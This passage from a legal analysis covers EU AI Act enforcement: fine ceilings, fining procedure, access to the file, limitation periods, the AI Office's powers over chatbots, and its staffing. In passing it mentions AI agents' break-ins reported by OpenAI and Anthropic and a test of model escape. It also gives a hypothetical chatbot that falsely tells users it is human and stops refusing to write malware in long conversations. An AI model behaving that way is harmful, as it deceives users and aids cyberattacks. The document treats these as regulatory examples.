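For a large company, the AI Act's ceiling for model providers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is lower than the maximum under the GDPR or the Digital Services Act. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches, and half as much for others. The Digital Services Act allows up to 6%, with no fixed alternative. For false answers to information requests, however, the Digital Services Act allows only 1%, which is less than the AI Act allows.

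Fines under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act have been far below the legal maximums. Ireland's data protection authority imposed the largest GDPR fine, €1.2 billion, on Meta in 2023. That was roughly a quarter of the maximum, based on Meta's 2022 revenue. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X in December 2025, was €120 million.

Article 101 doesn't specify which event the "preceding" financial year comes before. In competition law, it is normally the Commission's decision, not the breach. The difference is large for a fast-growing AI company. If its turnover was €10 billion in 2026 and €25 billion in 2027, the maximum fine would be €300 million for a decision in 2027 and €750 million for the same decision in 2028.

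It is also unclear whether the ceiling applies to each breach or to a whole decision. In competition law, the courts apply the limit separately to each infringement. If they did the same here, a provider that neglected a risk assessment and gave false answers about it could face fines of up to 6% in total. The provider would reply that the two breaches arose from the same conduct and that adding the fines together would be disproportionate.

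### Small companies

Under Article 99, small and medium-sized companies pay at most the *lower* of the percentage and the fixed amount. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus extended this protection to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps, for most Article 99 fines. Article 101 has no equivalent for either group.

If the lower limit applied, the small firm in the table could be fined at most €600,000, which is 3% of its €20 million annual turnover. Under Article 101 the maximum is €15 million, which is 25 times as much and three-quarters of its turnover.

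The Commission would be unlikely to impose a fine close to that, because Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate and a court could reduce a disproportionate one. But the small firm has to rely on the judgement of officials and judges, whereas the law limits the fine for a company of the same size that sells a high-risk AI system. The legislators may have assumed that only large companies would train general-purpose models, but that is no longer a safe assumption at a threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

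### Whose turnover counts

Large AI companies often belong to corporate groups. Article 101 refers only to providers and "their" turnover, without specifying whether that includes a parent company's turnover.

In competition law, the courts treat companies under common control as one "undertaking" and calculate the ceiling on fines from its total turnover. In *Deutsche Wohnen* and *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice applied this approach to the GDPR, whose preamble refers expressly to the competition-law concept.

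A provider could argue that the AI Act treats it as one company within a group. Article 99 uses "undertaking" when it sets percentages for national fines, but Article 101 does not. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council refer to "providers forming part of the same undertaking", which suggests that the two terms have different meanings.

The Commission could argue that fines must be dissuasive. If only the provider's own turnover counted, a group could put its models in a subsidiary with almost no revenue and limit its maximum fine to €15 million. The courts would probably find this persuasive, but they would have to add a word to Article 101 that the legislators used elsewhere and left out here. Whether the whole group's turnover counts could matter a great deal to xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, and much less to Google, which earns nearly all of Alphabet's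 revenue.

### How the Commission sets the amount

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and to keep the fine proportionate and appropriate. By all three measures, concealing for a year that a model had failed a test for biological weapons risk would be a much more serious breach than publishing a training summary two weeks late.

Article 99 gives national authorities a much longer list of factors to consider when setting fines than Article 101 gives the Commission. It includes the number of people affected, the company's size, any financial gain from the breach, how well the company cooperated, and whether it reported the breach itself. The Commission can probably weigh the same facts under the general principle of proportionality, but Article 101 doesn't require it to.

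The omission of self-reporting is unfortunate. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew, and a provider deciding whether to do the same would want to know that it could expect a smaller fine. Under competition law, a company that reveals a secret cartel can escape a fine altogether, and one that settles a cartel case gets a 10% reduction. Neither Article 101 of the AI Act nor the procedural regulation offers a fixed discount for self-reporting or settling. The Commission also does not appear to have published guidelines on calculating AI Act fines, although it has done so for competition cases.

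The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. This is clearly meant to reward companies that make such commitments, but Article 101 does not guarantee a reduction. A signatory that kept its promises under the Code and still broke the law would have a good case for a lower fine. If it ignored the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, the Commission could treat the promise as proof that the company knew what was expected of it. Meta has not signed the Code, so it cannot seek a lower fine for following it, but refusing to sign a voluntary code is not a breach that could justify a higher one.

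The term "periodic penalty payment" also appears in Article 101's sentence on amounts and in the procedural regulation, but neither gives the Commission the power to impose one on a model provider. Daily penalties exist only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

### Conduct before 2 August 2026

Article 101 began to apply on 2 August 2026, after the best-known incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time of the offence, and the EU courts apply this principle to competition fines. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore argue that they cannot be fined for anything they finished doing before that date. The Commission could answer that the companies knew the rules, which had bound them since August 2025, and that only the means of enforcement was new. The companies have the better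 argument, because breaching those rules did not carry a fine until Article 101 applied.

The argument doesn't help a provider whose breach continued into August. A company that had to report an incident in July and still had not done so in September was in breach while Article 101 applied. The same is true of a company whose risk assessment was still missing. A fine for a false answer to one of the Commission's formal requests would be the least open to the argument, since the Commission sent all of those requests after 2 August.

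### Opening a case

Chapters III to V of the European Commission's procedural regulation set out how a fining case proceeds. The Commission "may initiate proceedings" over any conduct listed in Article 101. The regulation doesn't require a particular level of suspicion, so opening a case means only that the Commission is considering a fine.

The Commission can request information, test a model or require measures before it opens a case, so it has little reason to open one early except to signal that a matter is serious. The regulation allows interim measures only before a case opens.

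The regulation sets no deadline for the next step. X's case under the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how long the process can take. The Commission opened the case in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X in December 2025.

### Preliminary findings and the reply

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The Act doesn't list what the findings must contain. In competition cases, the equivalent document must set out the essential facts and the legal case against the company, and the Commission can't later rely on an accusation the company had no chance to answer.

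The provider can reply in writing within a period set by the Commission, which must be at least 21 days. The March 2026 draft set a minimum of 14 days, as PPC Land reported. The provider can ask for an extension, as it can with a deadline for access to a model. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

The provider's reply can be no longer than 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters on each, or very roughly 39,000 English words in total. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they only supply evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so a provider can attach test results and logs but cannot move its legal arguments into an annex.

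The provider must write its reply in an official EU language and supply translations of documents in any other language, so a Chinese company might have to translate hundreds of pages of engineering records in three weeks. The provider must send the reply digitally, with a qualified electronic signature, a type that meets strict EU standards. If a file is unusable or contains a virus, the Commission can treat it as not received, but must give the sender a chance to fix the problem.

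The information in the reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. It is less certain that the Commission could fine a provider separately for a false reply, because Article 101 mentions false information only alongside Article 91 requests. The same doubt applies to a misleading remark in a structured dialogue.

The AI Act does not provide for an oral hearing, so providers have to put everything in writing. In a competition case, a company can insist on an oral hearing before a hearing officer who is independent of the investigators. A hearing could be useful in a dispute about AI safety, because the provider's engineers could answer technical questions directly.

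### Access to the file

To defend itself, the provider can ask to see the evidence in the Commission's file, but only after it has received the preliminary findings. The regulation gives the company and its outside advisers different access.

The company receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, after the Commission has removed business secrets and other confidential information. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see all the documents on the file without redactions, subject to a few exceptions. The company must give the Commission their names in advance, and they can't be company employees. The Commission decides how they get access and for how long, and can require them to read some documents on its premises.

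The advisers must not tell their client what the documents contain. If an adviser goes to work for the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, both the adviser and the provider must inform the Commission. The adviser must also confirm that they no longer have access to the confidential documents.

Suppose the Commission accuses a provider of failing to test whether its model could escape from a sealed environment. The Commission's file includes a rival's description of its own tests, which suggests that nobody in the industry was running that test at the time. The document would help the provider, but the provider never receives it because the preliminary findings don't mention it. The provider's outside expert can read the document but cannot discuss it with the engineers who ran the provider's tests.

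After receiving access, the expert has one week to ask the Commission for a version of a document that the company can see. The Commission grants such requests only exceptionally, when the document is indispensable for the defence. If the rival objects, the Commission can decide the terms of disclosure itself.

Even the advisers cannot see some documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the document's owner more than it would help the defence. The right of access also excludes internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel, so a provider would not normally see how panel members had argued over an alert about its model. But the Commission can disclose and use any information it needs to prove a breach.

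Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for a case agrees that others may get access to them under these rules. They can mark their business secrets, and the Commission must warn them before it discloses information they consider confidential, after which they have a week to object. A small firm that complained about its model supplier might still find this uncomfortable, since the supplier's lawyers could read its evidence in full.

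### Are the defence rights strong enough?

Little of the public criticism of the procedural regulation concerned the fining procedure. PPC Land reported that the business association AI & Partners cited the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter, but only in its complaint about access to models.

The rules on fines are also open to objections. The minimum of 21 days is shorter than the four weeks companies get in competition cases, even though a dispute over a frontier model may involve more difficult evidence. Outside advisers are a poorer substitute for the company's own staff than in a cartel case. A competition lawyer can understand an email about prices without the client's help, but only the people who trained a model may be able to explain an odd result in its safety tests.

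In the regulation's preamble, the European Commission says it asks for short written replies to keep proceedings efficient while respecting the right to be heard. On access to the file, it cites the Charter, which gives people a right to see their file but also protects confidentiality and business secrets. Before releasing a document to the company, the Commission must weigh the need to disclose it against the harm disclosure might cause.

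The case for using outside advisers is fairly strong. A file on AI safety could describe how several companies protect their model weights, and a provider under investigation should not be able to study its rivals' defences. Using advisers also saves time, since officials don't have to redact thousands of pages before anyone on the provider's side can read them. The one-week limit is harder to justify, because an expert may need longer than that just to find the documents that matter in a large technical file.

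A provider that is denied a document can raise this in court. In *Solvay v Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice annulled a decision against a chemical company that had not had proper access to the file. The company only had to show that the missing documents could have been useful to its defence, not that they would have changed the outcome. The Commission therefore risks having its decision annulled if it enforces the shortest time limits in a complicated case.

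Article 94, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, adds the general protections of the EU's market surveillance regulation, under which an authority must also tell a company how and by when it can challenge a decision. More specific rights override these protections, so a provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond instead of the usual ten working days. Article 101 requires the Commission to give the provider a chance to respond before imposing a fine, even in an urgent case.

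### Decision or closure

After considering the reply, the Commission either imposes a fine or closes the case by decision. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the case, the Commission must let that provider give its views before closing the case. Nobody else has this right, including people the model may have harmed.

The Commission does not need the member states' agreement to impose a fine. Article 101 only requires it to inform the AI Board about fines "as appropriate", whereas in competition cases it must first consult a committee of national authorities.

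Neither Article 101 nor the procedural regulation requires the Commission to publish a fine or announce that it has opened a case. By contrast, the Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on AI systems, including any penalties. The Commission will probably publish fines on providers of models, as it does in other fields. The procedural regulation seems to have been written with publication in mind, because it lets the Commission ask companies which parts of a decision contain business secrets. But these rules give a fined provider's customers no express right to learn the reasons for the fine.

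### Review by the courts

A provider can challenge a fine in the General Court, which is part of the Court of Justice of the EU. The provider has two months from receiving the decision, plus ten days to allow for distance. Either side can then appeal the General Court's ruling to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

Article 101 gives the court "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine. In most cases against the Commission, EU judges can only uphold or annul a decision. Here they can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the court recalculated a fine on the chemical company BASF for its part in a vitamin cartel and raised it by about €54,000.

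The court has unlimited jurisdiction only over the fine. If a provider challenges an order to withdraw a model, the court can annul the order but cannot replace it with one of its own.

Judges may find it hardest to decide how closely to examine the Commission's technical conclusions. In competition cases, the courts have traditionally left the Commission some discretion in complex economic assessments, but they check the evidence and reasoning thoroughly. Whether a provider's safeguards were good enough is even less settled than most economic questions, because experts still disagree about how to test them. A judge could reasonably conclude from this disagreement that the provider was not negligent.

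Challenging a fine in court does not automatically suspend it, but the Commission normally accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment while the case continues. Cases can take many years. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position. The General Court cancelled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed that judgment in 2024.

### Time limits

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues or recurs, the five years begin only when it stops. For example, if a provider should have published a training summary in September 2026 and still hasn't, the five years have not yet begun.

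Any step the Commission takes to investigate the breach restarts the five-year limitation period. The procedural regulation lists requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of a case. The Commission must impose the fine within ten years, however many times the period restarts.

In the following example, a provider breaches its cybersecurity duty by leaving a serious gap in the protection of its model weights, and closes the gap on 10 August 2026. The example's second date, 24 August, is when the AI Office actually sent its first requests for information, according to Mätzler. The other events are invented, and the dates do not reflect a rule that periods start on the next working day.

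| Date | Event | Last day for a fine if nothing else happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2026 | The provider closes the hole | 10 August 2031 |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office asks about the hole | 24 August 2031 |
| 15 January 2027 | The Commission opens a case | 15 January 2032 |
| 3 March 2031 | The AI Office asks for more documents | 3 March 2036 |
| 1 September 2033 | The AI Office asks again | 10 August 2036, because of the ten-year cap |

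The limitation period stops running while a decision is before the EU courts, and the cap is extended by the same amount. If the Commission fined this provider in 2030 and the courts annulled the decision three years later over a procedural mistake, the Commission would have until August 2039 to correct the mistake and impose a new fine.

These rules favour the Commission, which can restart the five-year limitation period by sending a letter. An invitation to a structured dialogue is enough, whether or not the provider answers. The list of steps that restart the period is not exhaustive, so a provider may not know whether a question in one of the AI Office's informal compliance dialogues has done so. Unlike competition law, the procedural regulation doesn't require the Commission to notify at least one of the companies involved before a step counts.

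A long period is still defensible for AI models, because a breach may come to light only after a whistleblower leaves the company or a flaw causes harm. But after ten years the model will almost certainly be out of use, and many of the people who could explain what happened will have left. The Commission seems satisfied with the approach, since in October it proposed the same five-year period and ten-year cap for cases about AI systems (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

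Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts this period, and the period pauses while the Commission allows the company time to pay. Member states must enforce the Commission's fines on their territory, but courts outside the EU have no such duty. A fine is therefore much easier to collect from Google, which has large offices and bank accounts in the EU, than from a developer in Asia whose only link to the EU is a page where people can download its model. The Commission's best leverage over such a developer is the threat of restricting the model.

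### No cases so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any fining case, preliminary findings or fines against a provider of a general-purpose AI model. The investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that Stanciuc describes could be the first fining cases.

If the Commission opened those cases in January 2027 and they took as long as the one against X, it would impose any fines around the end of 2028. It could move faster in a simpler case. To fine a provider that had not published a training summary, the Commission would have to prove little more than that the summary was missing and that the provider should have known it had to publish one.

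## Separate powers over products built on a provider's own model

Most companies that train a general-purpose AI model also sell a product built on it, such as a chatbot. The AI Act sets different duties, powers and fines for the model and the product. The Commission now supervises both when they come from the same company, and it has investigative powers over the product that the Act doesn't give it over the model.

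### Which products the Commission supervises

The 2024 wording of Article 75, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, already let the AI Office monitor and supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. The Digital Omnibus only widened this category, although Rijo describes it as new in 2026. The amended Article 75(1) also covers systems whose model comes from another company in the same corporate group. It makes the AI Office's competence exclusive, so national authorities cannot enforce the Act against these systems.

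The Digital Omnibus added AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Rijo names Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search among them. This category applies regardless of who made the underlying model.

The European Parliament and Council left some products built on a provider's own model to other authorities:

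- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, insofar as they fall under Article 74(6);
- systems for the administration of justice.

The third exception is badly drafted, because Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions. The exceptions don't apply to systems in very large platforms and search engines, which the AI Office still supervises.

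The AI Office supervises the providers of all these systems, but it supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If an insurance company uses OpenAI's chatbot to answer customers, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the insurer.

Some products will be hard to assign to a supervisor. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's open model doesn't become the provider of a new model, so a national authority would normally supervise its chatbot. If the company used enough computing power in fine-tuning to become the model's provider, the AI Office would supervise the chatbot instead. The text doesn't address a chatbot that sends some questions to its maker's own model and others to a rival's.

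A single supervisor can trace a fault through both the product and the model, but national authorities then depend on the AI Office to act. They do have a stronger right to an answer about these systems than about models. If an authority sends a reasoned request about one of these systems, the AI Office must reply within four months, either saying that it intends to use its powers or explaining why it won't.

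### Investigations and inspections

Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority. Many of these powers come from the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024). Legislators wrote it mainly for physical goods, but much of it suits software. For example, officials can acquire product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, so they could test a chatbot through an ordinary account without telling the company.

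The AI Office can use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open a formal investigation, and it must then notify the company.

As in competition cases, it can ask for information by simple request, which the company doesn't have to answer, or by binding decision.

According to Mätzler, the August letters to model providers were titled "Simple request for information". Article 75a makes that title even more confusing, because a simple request under that article must state that the company has no obligation to answer, whereas ignoring an Article 91 request can lead to a fine. A company that sells both a model and a chatbot needs to check which article a letter cites.

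The AI Office can also inspect a company's premises, which it cannot do when it investigates a model. Its officials may:

- enter business premises in the EU;
- examine and copy records;
- question staff and record their answers;
- seal rooms and files for as long as the inspection requires.

The AI Office must tell the national authority beforehand but does not have to warn the company. If the company resists, national authorities must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary.

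Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, but cannot demand its case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

Officials can enter premises only within the EU, but many leading developers do most of their engineering in the United States or China. Officials can also examine data "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", which probably covers a file on an American server if staff in Dublin can open it.

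The AI Office can also order a company to explain how its system works, give access to it, and keep relevant documents. An order to keep documents is useful for chatbots, because a company may routinely delete the logs that would show what went wrong.

### Orders and binding commitments

When the AI Office finds a breach, Article 75c requires it to adopt a formal decision saying so. Where relevant, the decision must also order the company to comply within a reasonable period. The company must then describe what it has done.

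Under the market surveillance regulation, officials can require the company to take many corrective measures, including fixing the product, warning its users, withdrawing it or making it inoperable. They can also set conditions the company must meet before offering the product. The AI Office must notify a country's national authority before restricting or withdrawing a system there.

If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else would work, the AI Office can require internet companies to restrict access to the website that offers it. This could matter for a chatbot whose maker has no office or assets in the EU. The Commission has no equivalent power over a model, because Article 93 covers only the model's provider.

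Under Article 75b, a company can avoid a finding of non-compliance by offering commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. These commitments can concern any relevant duty under the Act, whereas commitments about models can concern only systemic risks. The AI Office can fine a company for breaking commitments under Article 75b, but it is legally uncertain whether it can do so for commitments about models.

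### Fines and the 5% daily penalty

The AI Office's fines for AI systems follow Article 99 of the Act, which has three ceilings. In each case, the higher of the two figures applies to a large company:

- 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices;
- 3% or €15 million for other breaches, including disobeying an order or breaking a binding commitment;
- 1% or €7.5 million for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

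The highest ceiling on fines became more relevant on 2 December 2026, when a ban began to apply to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can breach the ban without intending its image generator for this purpose, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. For Alphabet, the maximum fine would be about €25 billion, or 7% of its 2025 turnover, compared with €10.7 billion for a breach of the rules on models.

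Article 101 allows fines on model providers only for intentional or negligent breaches, whereas Article 99 lists intent and negligence only as factors in setting the amount. Courts may still require intent or negligence for fines under Article 99. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court of Justice required one or the other for fines under the GDPR, which also lists them only as factors.

PPC Land reported in July that the AI Office had gained the power to impose a 5% daily penalty, and Article 75c(5) confirms this. The AI Office can use the penalty to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a binding request, take corrective action or keep its commitments. The penalty is not an additional punishment for the original breach, and it stops growing once the company complies.

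The ceiling is clumsily worded. For each day of delay, it allows up to 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", based on the previous financial year. Read literally, this could mean 5% of a whole year's turnover every day, which would add up to the full year's turnover in 20 days. The sensible reading applies "average daily" to turnover as well. The Digital Services Act uses almost the same phrase for the Commission's penalties, but its rule for national authorities clearly refers to average daily turnover.

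On that reading, the maximum for Alphabet would be:

€356 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €49 million a day

Alphabet would have to refuse to comply for 219 days before the daily penalties reached 3% of its annual turnover. A daily penalty is a good way to obtain an overdue document because the total rises steadily and the company can stop it at any time by handing over the document.

The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its work on a breach from the company, including staff and technical resources.

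### How the two sets of powers compare

| Subject | Models | AI systems under Article 75(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | One kind, with a possible fine for not answering | Voluntary request or binding decision |
| Technical testing | Evaluation under Article 92, which can include model weights | Orders for access, undercover samples and reverse engineering |
| Inspection of premises | None | Yes, in the EU |
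| Order to keep documents | None | Yes |
| Corrective measures | Article 93; measures against a systemic risk require an evaluation first | Broad list, with no prior evaluation required |
| Binding commitments | Systemic risks only; power to fine for a breach is uncertain | Any relevant duty; the AI Office can fine for a breach |
| Highest fine | 3% or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3% or €15 million for other breaches |
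| Highest fine for false information | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |
| Small and medium-sized companies | No lower ceiling | The lower of the two figures applies |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Recovery of costs | None | Yes |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 21 days | Ten working days, except in urgent cases |
| Qualified alerts from the scientific panel | Yes, with a decision due in two weeks | None |
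| Publication of decisions | Not required | Required, with the company's name and any penalty |

The powers over products are broader in most respects, but the Commission can demand more technical access to a model and fine a company more for lying about it.

The AI Office has one further power, which applies only to products. Some high-risk systems must pass an outside assessment before sale, and under Article 75(1e) the AI Office is responsible for the assessment of those it supervises. Accredited testing bodies carry out the assessment at the provider's expense. This power will matter little before December 2027, when the first rules for high-risk systems apply.

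### A fault in a chatbot

Suppose a company trains a model with systemic risk and sells a chatbot built on it. In long conversations, the chatbot stops following its original instructions. It starts telling users they are talking to a human adviser, and it no longer refuses to write malware.

The chatbot's false claim to be human is a problem with the product. Since 2 August, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The AI Office could order the company to correct the chatbot and could fine the company up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

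The malware is harder to tackle through the product, because the Act imposes no general duty to make a chatbot safe. The stricter safety requirements cover only high-risk systems, and according to a working paper from the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Even then, a general chatbot would be high-risk only if its provider intended it for a listed use, such as choosing job applicants.

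The malware problem falls under Article 55, one of the rules for models, which requires the company to assess and reduce the risk that its model helps people carry out cyberattacks. If the company never tested whether the model keeps refusing harmful requests throughout a long conversation, it may have breached that duty.

The AI Office could use both sets of powers, probably in this order:

1. Officials open ordinary accounts, reproduce the fault and record it.
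2. They order the company to explain how the chatbot handles long conversations and to keep its logs.
3. If the explanation points to the model, they request its risk assessment and test results under Article 91.
4. They evaluate the model under Article 92 if they need to establish how serious the risk is.

The right remedy depends on what causes the weakness. If the chatbot's software deletes the original instructions when a conversation gets too long, the company could repair the product without changing the model. But if the weakness comes from the model's training, every other company's product built on that model may share it. An order about the chatbot would not protect people who use those other products, so the Commission would need to require mitigation under Article 93.

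An inspection of the company's Dublin office might also turn up evidence about the model. Article 75a(8) limits the use of such information to the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the rules on models. However, officials must state the subject and purpose of an inspection. In *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use what it found in an inspection for a purpose other than the stated one, but could open a new inquiry into something it came across by chance. By analogy, the AI Office couldn't use a labelling problem as a pretext to search the Dublin office for safety tests, but if it came across a failed test while looking for the chatbot's logs, it could demand the same document under Article 91.

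The Commission could probably impose two fines, because hiding that a chatbot is AI and failing to assess a model's cyber risks are different breaches. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing a company twice for the same offence, so the two fines would need to be based on different facts.

If the chatbot belonged to a very large search engine, the Digital Services Act would also apply. In such cases, the preamble to the Digital Omnibus makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point. It also says that officials should use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, the Commission could have to ask the company for the same document twice.

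By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have opened an investigation under Article 75a.

### The draft regulation of October 2026

The procedural regulation of July 2026 applies only to models, so the Commission needs separate rules for cases about AI systems. It published a draft of these rules on 12 October and took comments until 9 November. According to Rijo, the draft covers access to the Commission's file, the protection of business secrets, and time limits for imposing and collecting fines.

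Much of the procedure for these products follows the rules for models. Companies would see the full file only through outside advisers, and any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine. Similar rules make sense because a company may face cases about its model and its chatbot at the same time.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft. It asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits.

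The Commission planned to adopt the regulation in the last quarter of 2026 but did not appear to have done so by early December. It can investigate without the regulation because Articles 75a to 75d already apply and guarantee companies access to the file on negotiated terms. The most obvious gap is that no rule yet specifies which steps restart the limitation period for these fines. This is unlikely to matter soon, because the five-year period for even the earliest breaches after 2 August 2026 will not end until August 2031.

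## Whether the AI Office has the means to use its powers

To use these powers well, the AI Office needs specialists who can question a frontier developer about its own technology. The Commission also has to be willing to act against large, mostly American companies despite the political consequences.

### Staff and budget

In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. The AI safety unit, which had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance unit, which had 34, do most of the enforcement work on models.

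Other counts of the safety unit's staff differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the number at 36. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament earlier in the year that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that The New York Times put the number at about 40 in late September. Departures and different ways of counting could explain the differences.

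The number of people who work on cases about models is less certain. The two units have 72 staff between them, but their lawyers also draft guidelines and help member states apply the rest of the Act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. The true figure is probably between 35 and 72.

The office has grown quickly from a low base. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted about 85 staff in December 2024, of whom about 30 were implementing the AI Act. By around September 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to at least 160, but seven months after the deadline it had 145.

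Less is known about the AI Office's funding. The Center for Future Generations, a think tank, puts it at €46.5 million, according to Transformer. The Commission does not appear to have published a separate budget for supervising models. It also pays outside contractors, including those building its tests for dangerous capabilities, so the staff figures understate its technical capacity.

### The posts planned for 2027

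The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the AI Office's new enforcement tasks. Fortune described this expansion as already under way in July, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications until 8 September for about 40 posts, which are probably the same ones. The Commission planned to fill them during 2027 and reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. It did not appear to have announced any appointments by early December.

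The Commission is looking for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technical roles closely match its powers and include testing models, protecting model weights, auditing companies' compliance, and assessing biological and cyber risks. The operations staff would track each provider and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines, which is necessary when more than 30 companies are answering questions at once.

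The staff contracts are less well suited to enforcement. They last one year at first and six at most. The Commission took two years to investigate and fine X under the Digital Services Act, and court challenges can take much longer. Some of the people who open a case against an AI company may therefore have left before a court rules on it.

### Two senior posts that stayed empty

The AI Office had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, called the post crucial and noted that the office still had no lead scientific adviser.

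The Commission advertised that second post in late 2024. It received dozens of applications but had not chosen anyone by the following May, according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025). It announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, just before enforcement began in August 2026.

Abate works on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. Verification means checking, often mathematically, that a system behaves as its designers specified. His role includes supporting the office's scientific assessment of models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His expertise is relevant, but he arrived too late to shape most of the office's preparations.

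The European Commission also lists Abate as a member of the scientific panel, which is meant to warn the AI Office. His advising the office from within is therefore awkward, but the panel would lose little if he did not vote on alerts.

### Why the office struggles to hire

Pay is an obstacle to hiring technical staff. Transformer found that AI Office salaries range from $55,000 to $120,000 and are taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

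Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Recruits must be EU citizens and know two EU languages, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists is very small and that many prefer to work in the United States or in cities such as London and Paris.

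The office has still attracted some strong people. Its early recruits included Jan Brauner, who had worked at Oxford and RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

That institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, which is more than twice the size of the AI Office's whole safety unit a year later. It began with £100 million, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts and pay more than normal civil service rates. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025.

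The comparison is not entirely fair to the Commission, because the British institute has no equivalent law to enforce. It can put its people into research and testing, while the AI Office also needs lawyers and case managers. Still, the British example shows that a government can build a large technical team if it relaxes its usual hiring rules. The Commission could shorten its hiring process, but it could not waive the EU citizenship requirement or raise pay as easily, because the staff rules cover all EU institutions.

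### How many people would be enough

Lawfare reported in May that the think tank Pour Demain had found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. The think tank recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030. Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units much sooner.

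If the Commission filled all 38 proposed posts and put everyone in those two units, the units would have 110 people, about two-thirds of Pour Demain's figure. Some of those people would work on AI systems, since the Digital Omnibus gave the office more products to supervise.

People who favour strong enforcement proposed both targets, and neither measures need precisely. The shortage strengthens Touzet's case for focusing on the few providers of the most capable models, at least for the next year. A handful of officials can establish that a company has not published a training summary, and a slightly larger team can read a risk assessment closely.

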